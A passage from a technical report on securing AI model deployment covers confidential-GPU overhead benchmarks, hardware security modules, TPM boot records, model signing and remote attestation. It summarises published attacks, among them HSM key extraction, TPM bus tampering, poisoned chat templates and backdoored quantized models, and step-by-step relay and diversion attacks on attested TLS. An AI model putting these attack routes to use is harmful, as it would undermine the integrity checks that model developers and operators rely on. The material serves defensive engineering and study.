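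This evidence concerns NVIDIA's products and should not be extended to the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds.

### Why the cost depends on the workload

Asad and Grunseid argue that operators will mostly give up protection if it halves their throughput, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a server produces per second. Protection slows the server mainly when data or instructions cross a protected boundary. The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in protected mode.

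The most common crossing occurs when the CPU submits work to the GPU. On a single B200 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. The added time does not depend on how long the GPU takes to do the work. A model can require nearly 200 submissions for each step of text generation, in which it produces one new token for every user in the batch.

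If a step takes time *t* without protection and the crossings add a fixed time *c*, the share of throughput lost is

*c* / (*t* + *c*).

One of their tests ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one B200 for eight users at once. Without protection, each step took about 4.5 milliseconds and involved about 185 submissions. Protection adds 12 microseconds per submission, which lengthens each step by 2.2 milliseconds to 6.7, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.2 / 6.7, or 33%. The measured loss was also 33%, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

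If a larger model or more users made the step ten times longer, with the same number of submissions, the loss would fall to 2.2 / 47.2, or just under 5%. Alternatively, the software could use a CUDA graph, which records the whole sequence of instructions once and replays it with a single command. If that cut the 185 submissions to five, the added time would be 0.06 milliseconds and the loss on the original short step would be about 1%.

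The formula is only a rough guide. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, the formula predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7. Recording the step as a graph reduced the increase to 0.09 milliseconds, which supports the general explanation. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds per submission as a minimum, since they measured about 31 on a system with eight protected GPUs.

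Moving the weights adds more delay per transfer but happens rarely. The same study reports encrypted transfers to the GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading 100 GB would take 10 seconds at the higher encrypted speed and 29 at the lower, instead of two. This hardly matters for a server that loads its model once and runs for days, but a server without enough GPU memory has to fetch some weights from the CPU at every step and will slow down badly. At 10 GB per second, fetching just 1 GB adds 100 milliseconds to each step.

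### What the benchmarks found

Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 model on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as they processed more requests together or gave the model longer inputs. Older H100 figures fit the same pattern, with a loss under 7% for a model of 8 billion parameters and almost none for one of 70 billion.

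The Blackwell measurements cover larger models. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server with eight B200s, changing only the protection settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may benefit from a low measured cost, but they also publish the unfavourable cases. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on B300s.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
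|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2, 7 billion parameters | Varied | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 16–64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | 1.5% |
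| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA's own tests show an average performance loss of just under 4%. Its headline figure is "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, but only two of the 14 tests lost 2% or less. The average loss is still modest, and the independent measurements for large models are in the same range.

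The 34–39% loss comes from a scheduling problem. SGLang, the serving software, normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In protected mode, that copy blocks further work, so the GPU sits idle between steps. The modified version moves the copy to a separate worker. The table exaggerates the improvement a little, because the modified software ran a much larger model, which would have lost less anyway. A separate timing on one GPU is better evidence. There, the modification cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without protection.

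These benchmarks are easy to get wrong. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%, because earlier jobs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they restarted the machine between runs. Protected mode also disables the usual timing and profiling tools because they could leak information, so operators have fewer ways to find out why a service is slow.

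A small model can also run entirely on a CPU. On a single Intel processor running Llama2, Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4.8–6.2% with SGX and 5.5–10.7% with TDX, compared with running directly on the hardware. Part of the TDX loss comes from using a virtual machine, which reduced throughput by 1.8–5.4% even without protection. Overheads were higher for models too large for one processor's memory. Across two processors, TDX reduced throughput by 12–24%, and the overhead of SGX rose as high as 230%, mainly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

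The GPU is far faster but costs more to rent. At the prices Chrapek and colleagues used, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU when it handled few requests. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. Intel, whose processors the study recommends, provided hardware and other support for it, but the result has a reasonable explanation, since a customer with little traffic pays for a GPU that is mostly idle.

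### Workloads that still pay heavily

When a model runs on several GPUs, the protection slows short answers proportionally more than long ones. Before the model writes its first token, it processes the whole prompt, and the GPUs exchange large amounts of data over encrypted NVLink connections. A long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. With eight B200s and 32 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A service that classifies documents in a word or two would be closer to the first figure.

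Long prompts can increase or reduce the performance loss, depending on how the operator divides the model between GPUs. When two GPUs shared the layers that relate each token to the others, the loss grew from 9% at 4,000 tokens of input to 14.5% at 32,000, because the GPUs had more encrypted data to exchange. In another model, each GPU ran those layers for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

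According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the dedicated hardware would encrypt at close to full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11–18% in direct transfers between GPUs. In collective operations, where all the GPUs combine their data, they measured 156 GB per second with protection and 185 without. They describe this as a loss of 10%, but it works out to 16%. Very small messages took about four times as long with protection.

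Training exchanges data between GPUs at every step, so this slowdown is unavoidable. On eight B200s, protection made each training step 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers speeds up the calculations but not the exchanges, and with 8-bit numbers, protection made the 41-billion-parameter model's steps 24% longer.

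Training runs that span many servers normally rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with protected mode, so the data have to travel through the CPU and its bounce buffers instead. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB per second for protected H100 servers, compared with 40 GB per second for unprotected ones. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so their 11–13% overhead applies to a single machine, and the overhead is likely to be higher on a large training cluster.

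## Hardware security modules, boot measurement and signed models

A TEE runs almost any program its owner loads, so it can serve a model, but a flaw in that program exposes everything inside. A hardware security module (HSM) performs only a short, fixed list of operations, such as generating a key, signing a digest or decrypting a small piece of data. It is far too slow to run a model, although some security planners have proposed sealed modules that would also compute on the model's weights.

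When a developer signs a model, an ordinary server hashes the files and sends the HSM a digest of a few dozen bytes. The HSM signs the digest with a key it generated itself and returns only the signature. An intruder on the server can obtain signatures only while the intrusion lasts, but a thief who copies a key, as attackers did with one of Microsoft's, can forge signatures until everyone stops accepting that key.

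The other difference is that an HSM can have sensors in its casing that erase the keys when someone breaks in, a response called *zeroization*. A server processor with a TEE has no such casing and keeps working if a technician opens the server and probes the memory modules.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

Buyers usually compare HSMs by their rating under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic products. The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), sets out four levels and leaves most of the technical detail to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates the results. The security testing company atsec (2019) summarises the physical requirements.

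| Level | Physical requirement | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | No special obstacle to opening the device |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | Opening it should leave visible damage |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and tamper detection and response on covers and doors | Opening a cover should erase the keys |
| 4 | A tamper-detecting envelope around the module, protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defences against induced faults | Breaking in from any side should erase the keys |

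Level 2 depends on somebody inspecting the device, because a seal can show tampering but cannot stop a thief from taking the keys. Level 3 devices respond to tampering automatically, but the requirement applies mainly to covers and doors. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which never came into force, explains the intent of level 4 more fully than the final standard does. Under the draft, the protection should form a complete envelope and respond to every unauthorised attempt at physical access.

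NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The warning is justified, since researchers have broken several devices that had passed formal evaluations.

### Quorum approval

An HSM will sign whatever an authorised user submits, so a rogue engineer with the right password could have it sign an altered model.

*Quorum approval* prevents any one person from getting a model signed alone. The owner registers *n* approvers, each with their own smart card or key, and the HSM signs only after *m* of them have authorised the request. If *m* is three and *n* is five, a rogue approver needs two accomplices, and the company can still release a model when two approvers are away. Requiring all five would raise the number of accomplices to four, but one lost card would then stop every release.

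Requiring several people to sign also partly protects against executives who can override security controls. An executive can order one engineer to sign, but would find it harder to persuade three people in different departments. The protection is much weaker if all three report to that executive.

Some products require the quorum only to unlock a key, after which a program can request any number of signatures until someone locks the key again. For a model release, it is safer to require approval for each signature, because the approvers then authorise one particular digest. They also need to know which model that digest belongs to. If all three read the digest from the same compromised screen, they may unknowingly approve the wrong model, so each should compute it on a separate machine.

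A FIPS certificate does not show whether one person can sign alone. According to atsec's summary, level 4 requires multi-factor authentication of operators, and levels 3 and 4 allow *split knowledge*, in which several people each hold part of a key, for entering keys by hand. Neither measure requires more than one person to approve a signature.

### How HSMs have failed

Most HSMs accept commands through a standard interface called PKCS#11, which dates from 1995. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) traces the first attacks on it to work by Clulow in 2003. These attacks used only permitted commands, each of which worked as specified, but the combination revealed in readable form a sensitive key that was supposed to stay inside the device.

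Owners can prevent this by limiting what each key may do. A key that signs models, for example, needs only permission to sign. The 2021 paper proposes a configuration for HSMs in the cloud and proves its security properties with Tamarin, a tool that analyses every sequence of actions a model allows. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) shows the danger of guessing at a safe configuration. Its software searched for attacks on deliberately vulnerable set-ups and found them very quickly, in one case by creating a new key instead of using an existing one. The paper says that PKCS#11 as a whole is well known not to protect sensitive keys, but that manufacturers may support only a safe subset.

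In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, researchers at the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, presented a much more serious compromise. Flaws in the software of a major manufacturer's HSM let an attacker without a password take full control remotely and extract its keys. They also used a flaw in the firmware signature check to install altered firmware that survived later updates. The manufacturer issued corrected firmware. Even a small set of operations takes a good deal of software to implement, and an error in that software can undo all the physical protection.

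Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, described a different failure in *EUCLEAK* (2024). One step in creating a signature took a slightly variable time on Infineon's secure chips, which let Roche recover the signing key from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack needs physical access and specialised equipment. It affected YubiKey login devices and an inexpensive HSM, the YubiHSM 2. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations. Yubico, which makes both products, replaced Infineon's code in new versions, but owners cannot update the firmware on the older login devices.

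MITRE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, states that an attacker could reach the internal components of certain Entrust nShield appliances without leaving signs of entry. A related record from GCVE (2025) describes how such an attacker could also gain debugging access to the board that manages the chassis, and lists corrected software versions.

Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) emphasises that the keys are on a separate card inside the appliance, which the testers did not reach. The company knew of no attacks on customers and issued an update that blocks the USB route the testers used. This is the manufacturer's own account, but it fits the two records, neither of which mentions stolen keys. Even with the update, someone could remove the label without leaving a sign, so customers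 still need a locked room and a record of who enters it.

### Recording what a computer booted

An HSM can sign the approved model, but it cannot detect what software another server is running. The boot record kept by a trusted platform module (TPM) provides some of that information.

The record is a set of *platform configuration registers* inside the TPM. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only *extend* the register with a new measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

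new value = hash(old value || measurement)

The symbol || means that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. Each value depends on the previous one, so the final value depends on all the measurements and their order.

Real digests are too long for a worked example, so suppose that every measurement is a number below 97 and that the "hash" of an old value *v* and a measurement *m* is the remainder when 7*v* + 3*m* + 5 is divided by 97. The computer starts up twice. Each time, the register starts at 0 and the computer loads its firmware, then a boot loader, then the operating system's kernel. Before the second run, an attacker changes only the boot loader.

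| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 41 | 12 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 40 | 24 | 71 | 20 |
| Kernel | 25 | 54 | 25 | 26 |

The kernel is identical in both runs, but the register ends at 26 instead of 54. Each stage measures the next one before handing over control, so the firmware records the altered boot loader before it runs. The boot loader can then record a false measurement of the kernel, but it cannot remove the measurement the firmware made of it.

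It could try to restore the final value by extending the register once more. This is easy with the toy function, where a further measurement of 85 brings the register back to 54. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, finding a suitable measurement would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is not feasible.

Nothing measures the first code that runs at boot, so it has to be part of the root of trust. An attacker who can replace it can make it report approved measurements for everything that loads afterwards.

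A TPM keeps the record but does not stop altered software from running. *Secure boot*, a separate mechanism, blocks software without an accepted signature. The TPM can also *seal* a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only when the registers hold certain values. An operator who stores the weights on that disk can therefore prevent a machine that has booted altered software from reading them. Legitimate updates also change the registers, so the operator has to prepare new expected values before each update.

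The boot record normally stops at the operating system. Linux can add hashes of files as programs open them, and a serving program could add the digest of a model's manifest, which lists all the model's files and their hashes. Intel TDX's runtime registers use the same extend operation. In either case, the registers do not change if an administrator later overwrites the weights in memory.

### Attacks on TPMs

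Many TPMs are separate chips, connected to the processor by a few exposed wires on the circuit board. In 2019, Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security showed that someone with access to those wires could read a disk encryption key as the TPM released it. The TPM had correctly checked the boot record, but it then sent the key unencrypted. Requiring a PIN before the TPM releases the key prevents the attack on a stolen laptop, but is impractical for a server that has to restart unattended.

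Tampering with the same wires can also threaten integrity. Jeremy Boone of NCC Group, a security consultancy, built TPM Genie (2018), a device that could change measurements on their way to the TPM, so modified software could leave an approved record. Version 2.0 of the TPM standard supports encrypted and authenticated commands, and in 2024 the Linux kernel gained support for using them in its own exchanges with the TPM. This cannot protect measurements that the firmware sends before the kernel starts.

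Putting the TPM's functions in the main processor's firmware removes the exposed wires but leaves other weaknesses. In *TPM-Fail* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long signatures took. The attack on Intel's TPM also worked over a network. Someone who holds a TPM's signing key can forge the reports that a remote verifier relies on. Intel released a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics released a corrected chip.

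*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) extracted the full internal state of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's power supply. The attack took hours of physical access. The weakness is in the hardware, so it is hard to repair in processors already sold. A long passphrase used alongside the TPM would still have protected an encrypted disk.

TPMs can also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2025, the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, disclosed a flaw in its reference code that could let a local user read data beyond the end of a buffer or crash the TPM. The group corrected the code, and manufacturers had to distribute their own updates.

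### Open roots of trust

Customers normally have to accept the manufacturer's description of the circuit and code that start a chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra in 2022 to try to make both public. It is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips.

Caliptra starts by running unchangeable code in the chip that checks and measures the next piece of firmware. Like the H100, it derives a signing key from the chip's secret and that measurement, so altered firmware could not sign reports as the approved version. Caliptra also records measurements of the chip's other firmware. Because it is inside the chip, no exposed wires run between it and the components it measures. OpenTitan, a project that Google started with several partners, publishes a design for a complete security chip.

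Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders look for errors and gives several manufacturers a common design to test. It doesn't let a customer confirm that a finished chip matches the published design, or that the factory kept no copy of the chip's secret, so the manufacturer remains part of the trusted computing base.

### Signing a model and checking it before loading

A released model consists of several weight files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces the model processes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, recommends one signature over a manifest of all these files. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid.

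The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) defines a common format for signing models (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The Open Source Security Foundation developed it with Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. When the signing key is in an HSM, the process has five steps.

1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each path with its digest in a manifest.
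2. It asks the HSM to sign the manifest.
3. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the server checks that the signing key belongs to someone whose models it accepts and that the signature is valid.
5. It hashes the files it has received and compares them with the manifest. If any digest differs, it should not load the model.

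CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature right after download and again just before loading. It also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. A developer can sign the model after training and again at publication, then compare the manifests.

The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that implements OMS, describes how to sign through PKCS#11. The signing program can read the HSM's PIN from a file. This is convenient for automated releases, but it lets anyone who takes over the server running the program use the key, so a quorum for each signature is worth requiring.

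The software can also sign without a long-lived key. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. There is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign a model. The developer can spot signatures made in their name if somebody checks the log.

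Adoption is still limited. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF counts Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work there as an experiment, and HiddenLayer calls it a prototype. The October 2025 release of the signing software was still labelled "alpha". *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered the model hub Hugging Face and three registries for other software, found that mandates increase the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improve their quality. OMS supplies the tools. NVIDIA's policy resembles a mandate, but it covers only NVIDIA's own models and does not show how many users check the signatures.

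Signature checking is also weaker when the model, the signature and the certificate used to check it all come from the same distributor. NVIDIA tells users to download all three from NGC's own services, so an attacker who controlled those services could supply matching files. This is an exception to CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. Users are better protected if they obtain the certificate separately or keep a copy from an earlier download.

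### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed the model's files. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can attach signed claims about training data or test scores, but those claims can be false even when the signature is valid.

CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but the attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds built its software, and the company then signed the result as usual. An HSM would not have prevented this, and quorum approval would have helped only if the approvers had examined more than the digest.

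The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when developers sign the weights but leave out the templates that wrap each user's message. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable code. An operator who writes a system prompt after receiving the model has to sign the prompt too, because the developer's manifest cannot include it.

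To fit a model on a smaller computer, many people run a *quantized* version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, instead of the files the developer signed. This version often comes from someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file, partly because the format has no field for the software environment used for the conversion.

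The person who made the conversion could sign the new file, but the signature would only identify the publisher, not show that the file came from the developer's weights. Someone who had added a backdoor could sign it just as easily. Liu and Tsai found that the problem is fixable. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, they reproduced seven of eight files on an ordinary x86 processor by adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact quantization recipe. They also tried using statistical tests to distinguish tampering from harmless differences, but the tests missed a targeted edit, so Liu and Tsai recommend exact reproduction.

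An old signature also stays valid, so if a developer withdraws a model because of a dangerous flaw, an administrator can reinstall it and it will pass every check described above. The server needs a list of currently approved manifests, and that list needs protection against being replaced with an older version.

A remote user cannot tell from a published signature whether the server checked it or which model is answering. The operator could publish a valid signature for one model and run another.

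## Remote attestation and key release, and what formal analysis has found

Remote attestation, the hardware's signed report of what software a server is running, lets a distant party check the server before trusting it. A developer can protect a model on somebody else's machine by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to a server with an acceptable report, a method called *key release*.

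Opaque, which sells confidential computing software, defines the usual terms in its documentation. *Evidence* is the set of claims in the signed report. An *endorsement* is a statement, usually from the manufacturer, that the hardware can collect and sign those claims reliably. *Reference values* are the measurements the verifier expects to find in the evidence.

### From the challenge to the decrypted weights

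NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes such an exchange for AI servers. A typical version, with the product names removed and some detail added from the processor makers' designs, has seven steps.

1. A program inside the confidential virtual machine asks a *key broker*, a service outside the server, for the model's key. The broker replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
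2. The program creates a temporary key pair. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and passes the result to the hardware, which copies it into the report without interpreting it.
3. The hardware adds the launch measurement, its firmware version and the machine's security settings. It signs the report with a key that the virtual machine cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already holds. On an AMD server, the firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version.
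5. The verifier confirms that the report contains the right nonce and compares the measurements with the reference values. It also applies the owner's policy, which might reject old firmware or a machine in debugging mode.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key from step 2 and sends it to the virtual machine.
7. The program decrypts the key and uses it to decrypt the weights in private memory.

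The nonce prevents an administrator from reusing a report from an approved launch after changing the software. The temporary public key prevents an attacker from collecting the model's key by forwarding a genuine report. Someone who steals the hardware's signing key, or finds a flaw in the software that produces the reports, can still forge them.

The processor's report covers only the virtual machine, but the model runs mostly on the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the virtual machine therefore collects evidence from the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to the same nonce. The verifier can send the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online attestation service, but the decision then also depends on that service.

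Intel considers the combined check more secure than checking the GPU alone, because the processor's TEE establishes trust in a protected GPU and manages the data it receives. A genuine GPU in protected mode could be attached to a virtual machine running altered software without any change to the GPU's own report. The shared nonce shows that both reports are recent, but not that the two devices are connected. To establish the connection, the verifier relies on the measured software in the virtual machine, which set up the encrypted session with the GPU and requested its report.

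### A change to one line of the system prompt

Suppose a developer wants to run a model with 70 billion parameters in a customer's data centre. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 140 GB. The developer encrypts it with a 32-byte key, using a method that also detects changes to the encrypted file, and stores the result on the customer's disks.

The developer encrypts the model's 32-byte key with another key, which never leaves an HSM. After a successful attestation, the HSM decrypts the model's key internally and encrypts it again for the virtual machine. The HSM therefore processes only a few dozen bytes, not the 140 GB model. The customer's administrator never sees the model's key, and so cannot prepare an altered model that the server would accept.

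The administrator tries something easier. The system prompt contains the line "Never recommend a dose of medication", and the administrator deletes the word "Never".

If the prompt is on the virtual machine's read-only disk, the boot code can contain a digest of that disk, and the launch measurement covers the boot code. If the administrator alters the disk without updating the digest, the virtual machine detects the change and refuses to read the disk. Updating the digest makes the disk readable but changes the launch measurement.

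Many operators would instead keep the prompt in a separate settings file, which the serving program fetches after it starts. The measurement then covers the program but not the file's contents. The table compares the updated boot code with the separate settings file.

| Check | Prompt measured, boot code updated | Prompt not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Report's signature and certificates | Valid | Valid |
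| Launch measurement | Differs from the reference value | Matches |
| Key broker's decision | Refuses | Approves |
| The 140 GB of weights | Stay encrypted | Decrypt correctly |
| What users receive | No service | The approved model with an altered instruction |

In the unmeasured case, the checks correctly show that the hardware is genuine, the program is approved and the weights are unchanged, but the model now recommends doses.

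If the prompt is measured, even a legitimate edit requires a new reference value and a restart. The developer can avoid this by putting a public key in the measured program and having the program accept only signed prompts. The program must also check version numbers, because old signatures stay valid. Neither method stops an intruder who later breaks into the virtual machine.

### Who has to be trusted for what

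NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the parties to an arrangement like this one, in which a company runs a proprietary model on its own premises without seeing the weights. The table omits the end user, who only supplies inputs.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, virtual machine image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
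| Owner of the data | Rules for data, list of approved users | Deciding what data may enter | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Host machine, firmware, network and storage | Availability and correct launches | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Attestation and measurement tools | Correct measurements and patches | Production keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
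| Application developer | Gateway, access control and prompt handling | The application's behaviour | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, policies and HSM settings | Enforcing the policy and keeping an audit record | Running the host or virtual machine, by default |

The key-release authority has the most power over integrity. Someone who controls the reference values can add the measurement of an altered image to the approved list, and every later check will pass without any chip having failed. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats the design does not stop, along with a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable serving code, side channels and physical attacks.

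It therefore matters who fills that role. In NVIDIA's process for virtual machines, the model provider loads its keys and policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. If the platform operator's staff also administer that system, the separation shown in the table disappears. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, a lighter way of packaging software, the platform operator helps register the reference values, even though the design is meant to guard against that operator. A model provider worried about tampering would do better to run the key broker itself, or to require several approvers for each change to the list, as some companies do for signatures from an HSM.

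Prompt handling is another weak point. NVIDIA makes the application developer responsible for it, and the developer's gateway receives requests before the protected virtual machine does. If the gateway adds the system prompt, the virtual machine's attestation report does not cover that prompt.

In a public cloud, the provider often has a larger role in attestation than the theory suggests. Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, compared Amazon, Microsoft and Google in July 2025. Only Amazon offered virtual machine firmware that outsiders could inspect and rebuild. Only Microsoft ran the virtual TPM, a software version of the boot-recording chip, inside the confidential virtual machine. Amazon and Google let customers fetch the raw evidence directly, but Microsoft did not. Customers who cannot fetch the evidence or rebuild the firmware have to trust what the provider tells them about it.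 ANSSI asks providers to support attestation of the whole trusted computing base.

### Publishing the reference values

A *transparency log* makes it harder to approve an altered image secretly. It is a public list that nobody can edit without detection, like Sigstore's log of signatures. The developer publishes the measurement of every release there, and a user's software connects only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

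The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The log's operator signs that final hash. To prove that a measurement is among a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 intermediate hashes (since 2²⁰ is about a million), and the user's software recomputes the final hash. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the signed hashes they receive.

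This prevents a developer, or someone who has coerced one, from secretly approving a special version for a single customer, because that version would have to appear in public. But harmful releases can be logged as well as safe ones, so somebody has to examine the entries. Reviewers can learn little from a measurement, which is only a string of digits, unless they can also obtain the software and rebuild it to get the same value.

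Logs can cover prompts as well as programs. NCC Group's 2025 audit of WhatsApp's message summaries examined the transparency proofs for the prompts given to the language model. If the dosing assistant's software accepted only logged prompts, the administrator could not change the prompt without publishing the edit.

Some measurements are hard to publish because they differ between machines. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, which covers its network devices, includes only boot registers that stay the same across hardware and configurations. An owner who wants to check the other registers must record the expected values for each machine.

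### What a protocol proof shows

An attestation exchange can be insecure even when every message in it is correct. Researchers look for such flaws by describing the protocol in a formal language and having a program, usually ProVerif or Tamarin, search for attacks. If the search finishes, it produces either a proof that a stated property always holds or a sequence of messages that breaks it.

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) illustrates the assumptions behind such proofs. Its Tamarin model uses a Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network and can read, block, alter and replay every message. The model allows any number of simultaneous sessions, so the result is not limited to a few tested cases. It also treats encryption and hashing as perfect, represents outside services as black boxes, and assumes a secure channel for one key exchange that the design leaves unspecified. The proof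 does not cover an attacker who breaks any of these assumptions.

The properties are precise but narrow. *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing* analyses Arm CCA in ProVerif with a query of this form:

event(accepted(data)) ⇒ event(sent(data))

The property requires that whenever the verifier accepts data as evidence, the genuine hardware sent those data. The model assumes that the verifier already has the right public key for the platform and that two components inside the chip communicate securely. A successful proof would rule out forged evidence under those assumptions, but would not show that the reported software is safe or that the reference values are right.

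Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* examined Arm CCA and Intel TDX, including how the platform is initialised. It found that integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed for TDX under the trusted computing base that Intel claimed. Earlier models had missed the problem because they left out initialisation and covered only the attestation exchange. The finding concerns Intel's account of which components a customer must trust, and does not give an outsider a way to break into a TDX machine.

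### The right report from the wrong machine

People reach most AI services over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key. This identifies the server but not the software it runs. *Attested TLS* adds a report from the server's hardware, so the client can check the software too.

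Some designs send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, which removes the check on the server's identity. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard called TLS-a. The client learns that a genuine TEE is running the right software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker can redirect the connection to any other machine running the same software in a TEE, which the researchers call a *diversion attack*. An attacker who has compromised one such machine anywhere in the world can use it against every client of the service. Usama and Peg (2026) add that the hardware does not measure the server's hostname, so the report cannot reveal that the connection has gone to a different data centre.

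A *relay attack* is different because the report really does come from the intended server. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe it for designs that send the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The full paper, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, passed peer review for the security conference ESORICS. In a typical design, the attack requires the private key that the server uses for the handshake. With that key, it works as follows:

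1. The client starts a connection and sends a nonce, which the attacker intercepts.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server and passes on the nonce.
3. The server returns a genuine report containing the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the client and uses the stolen private key to complete the client's handshake.
5. The client finds a valid signature, the right measurement, its own nonce and the expected public key. It accepts the connection and sends its data to the attacker.

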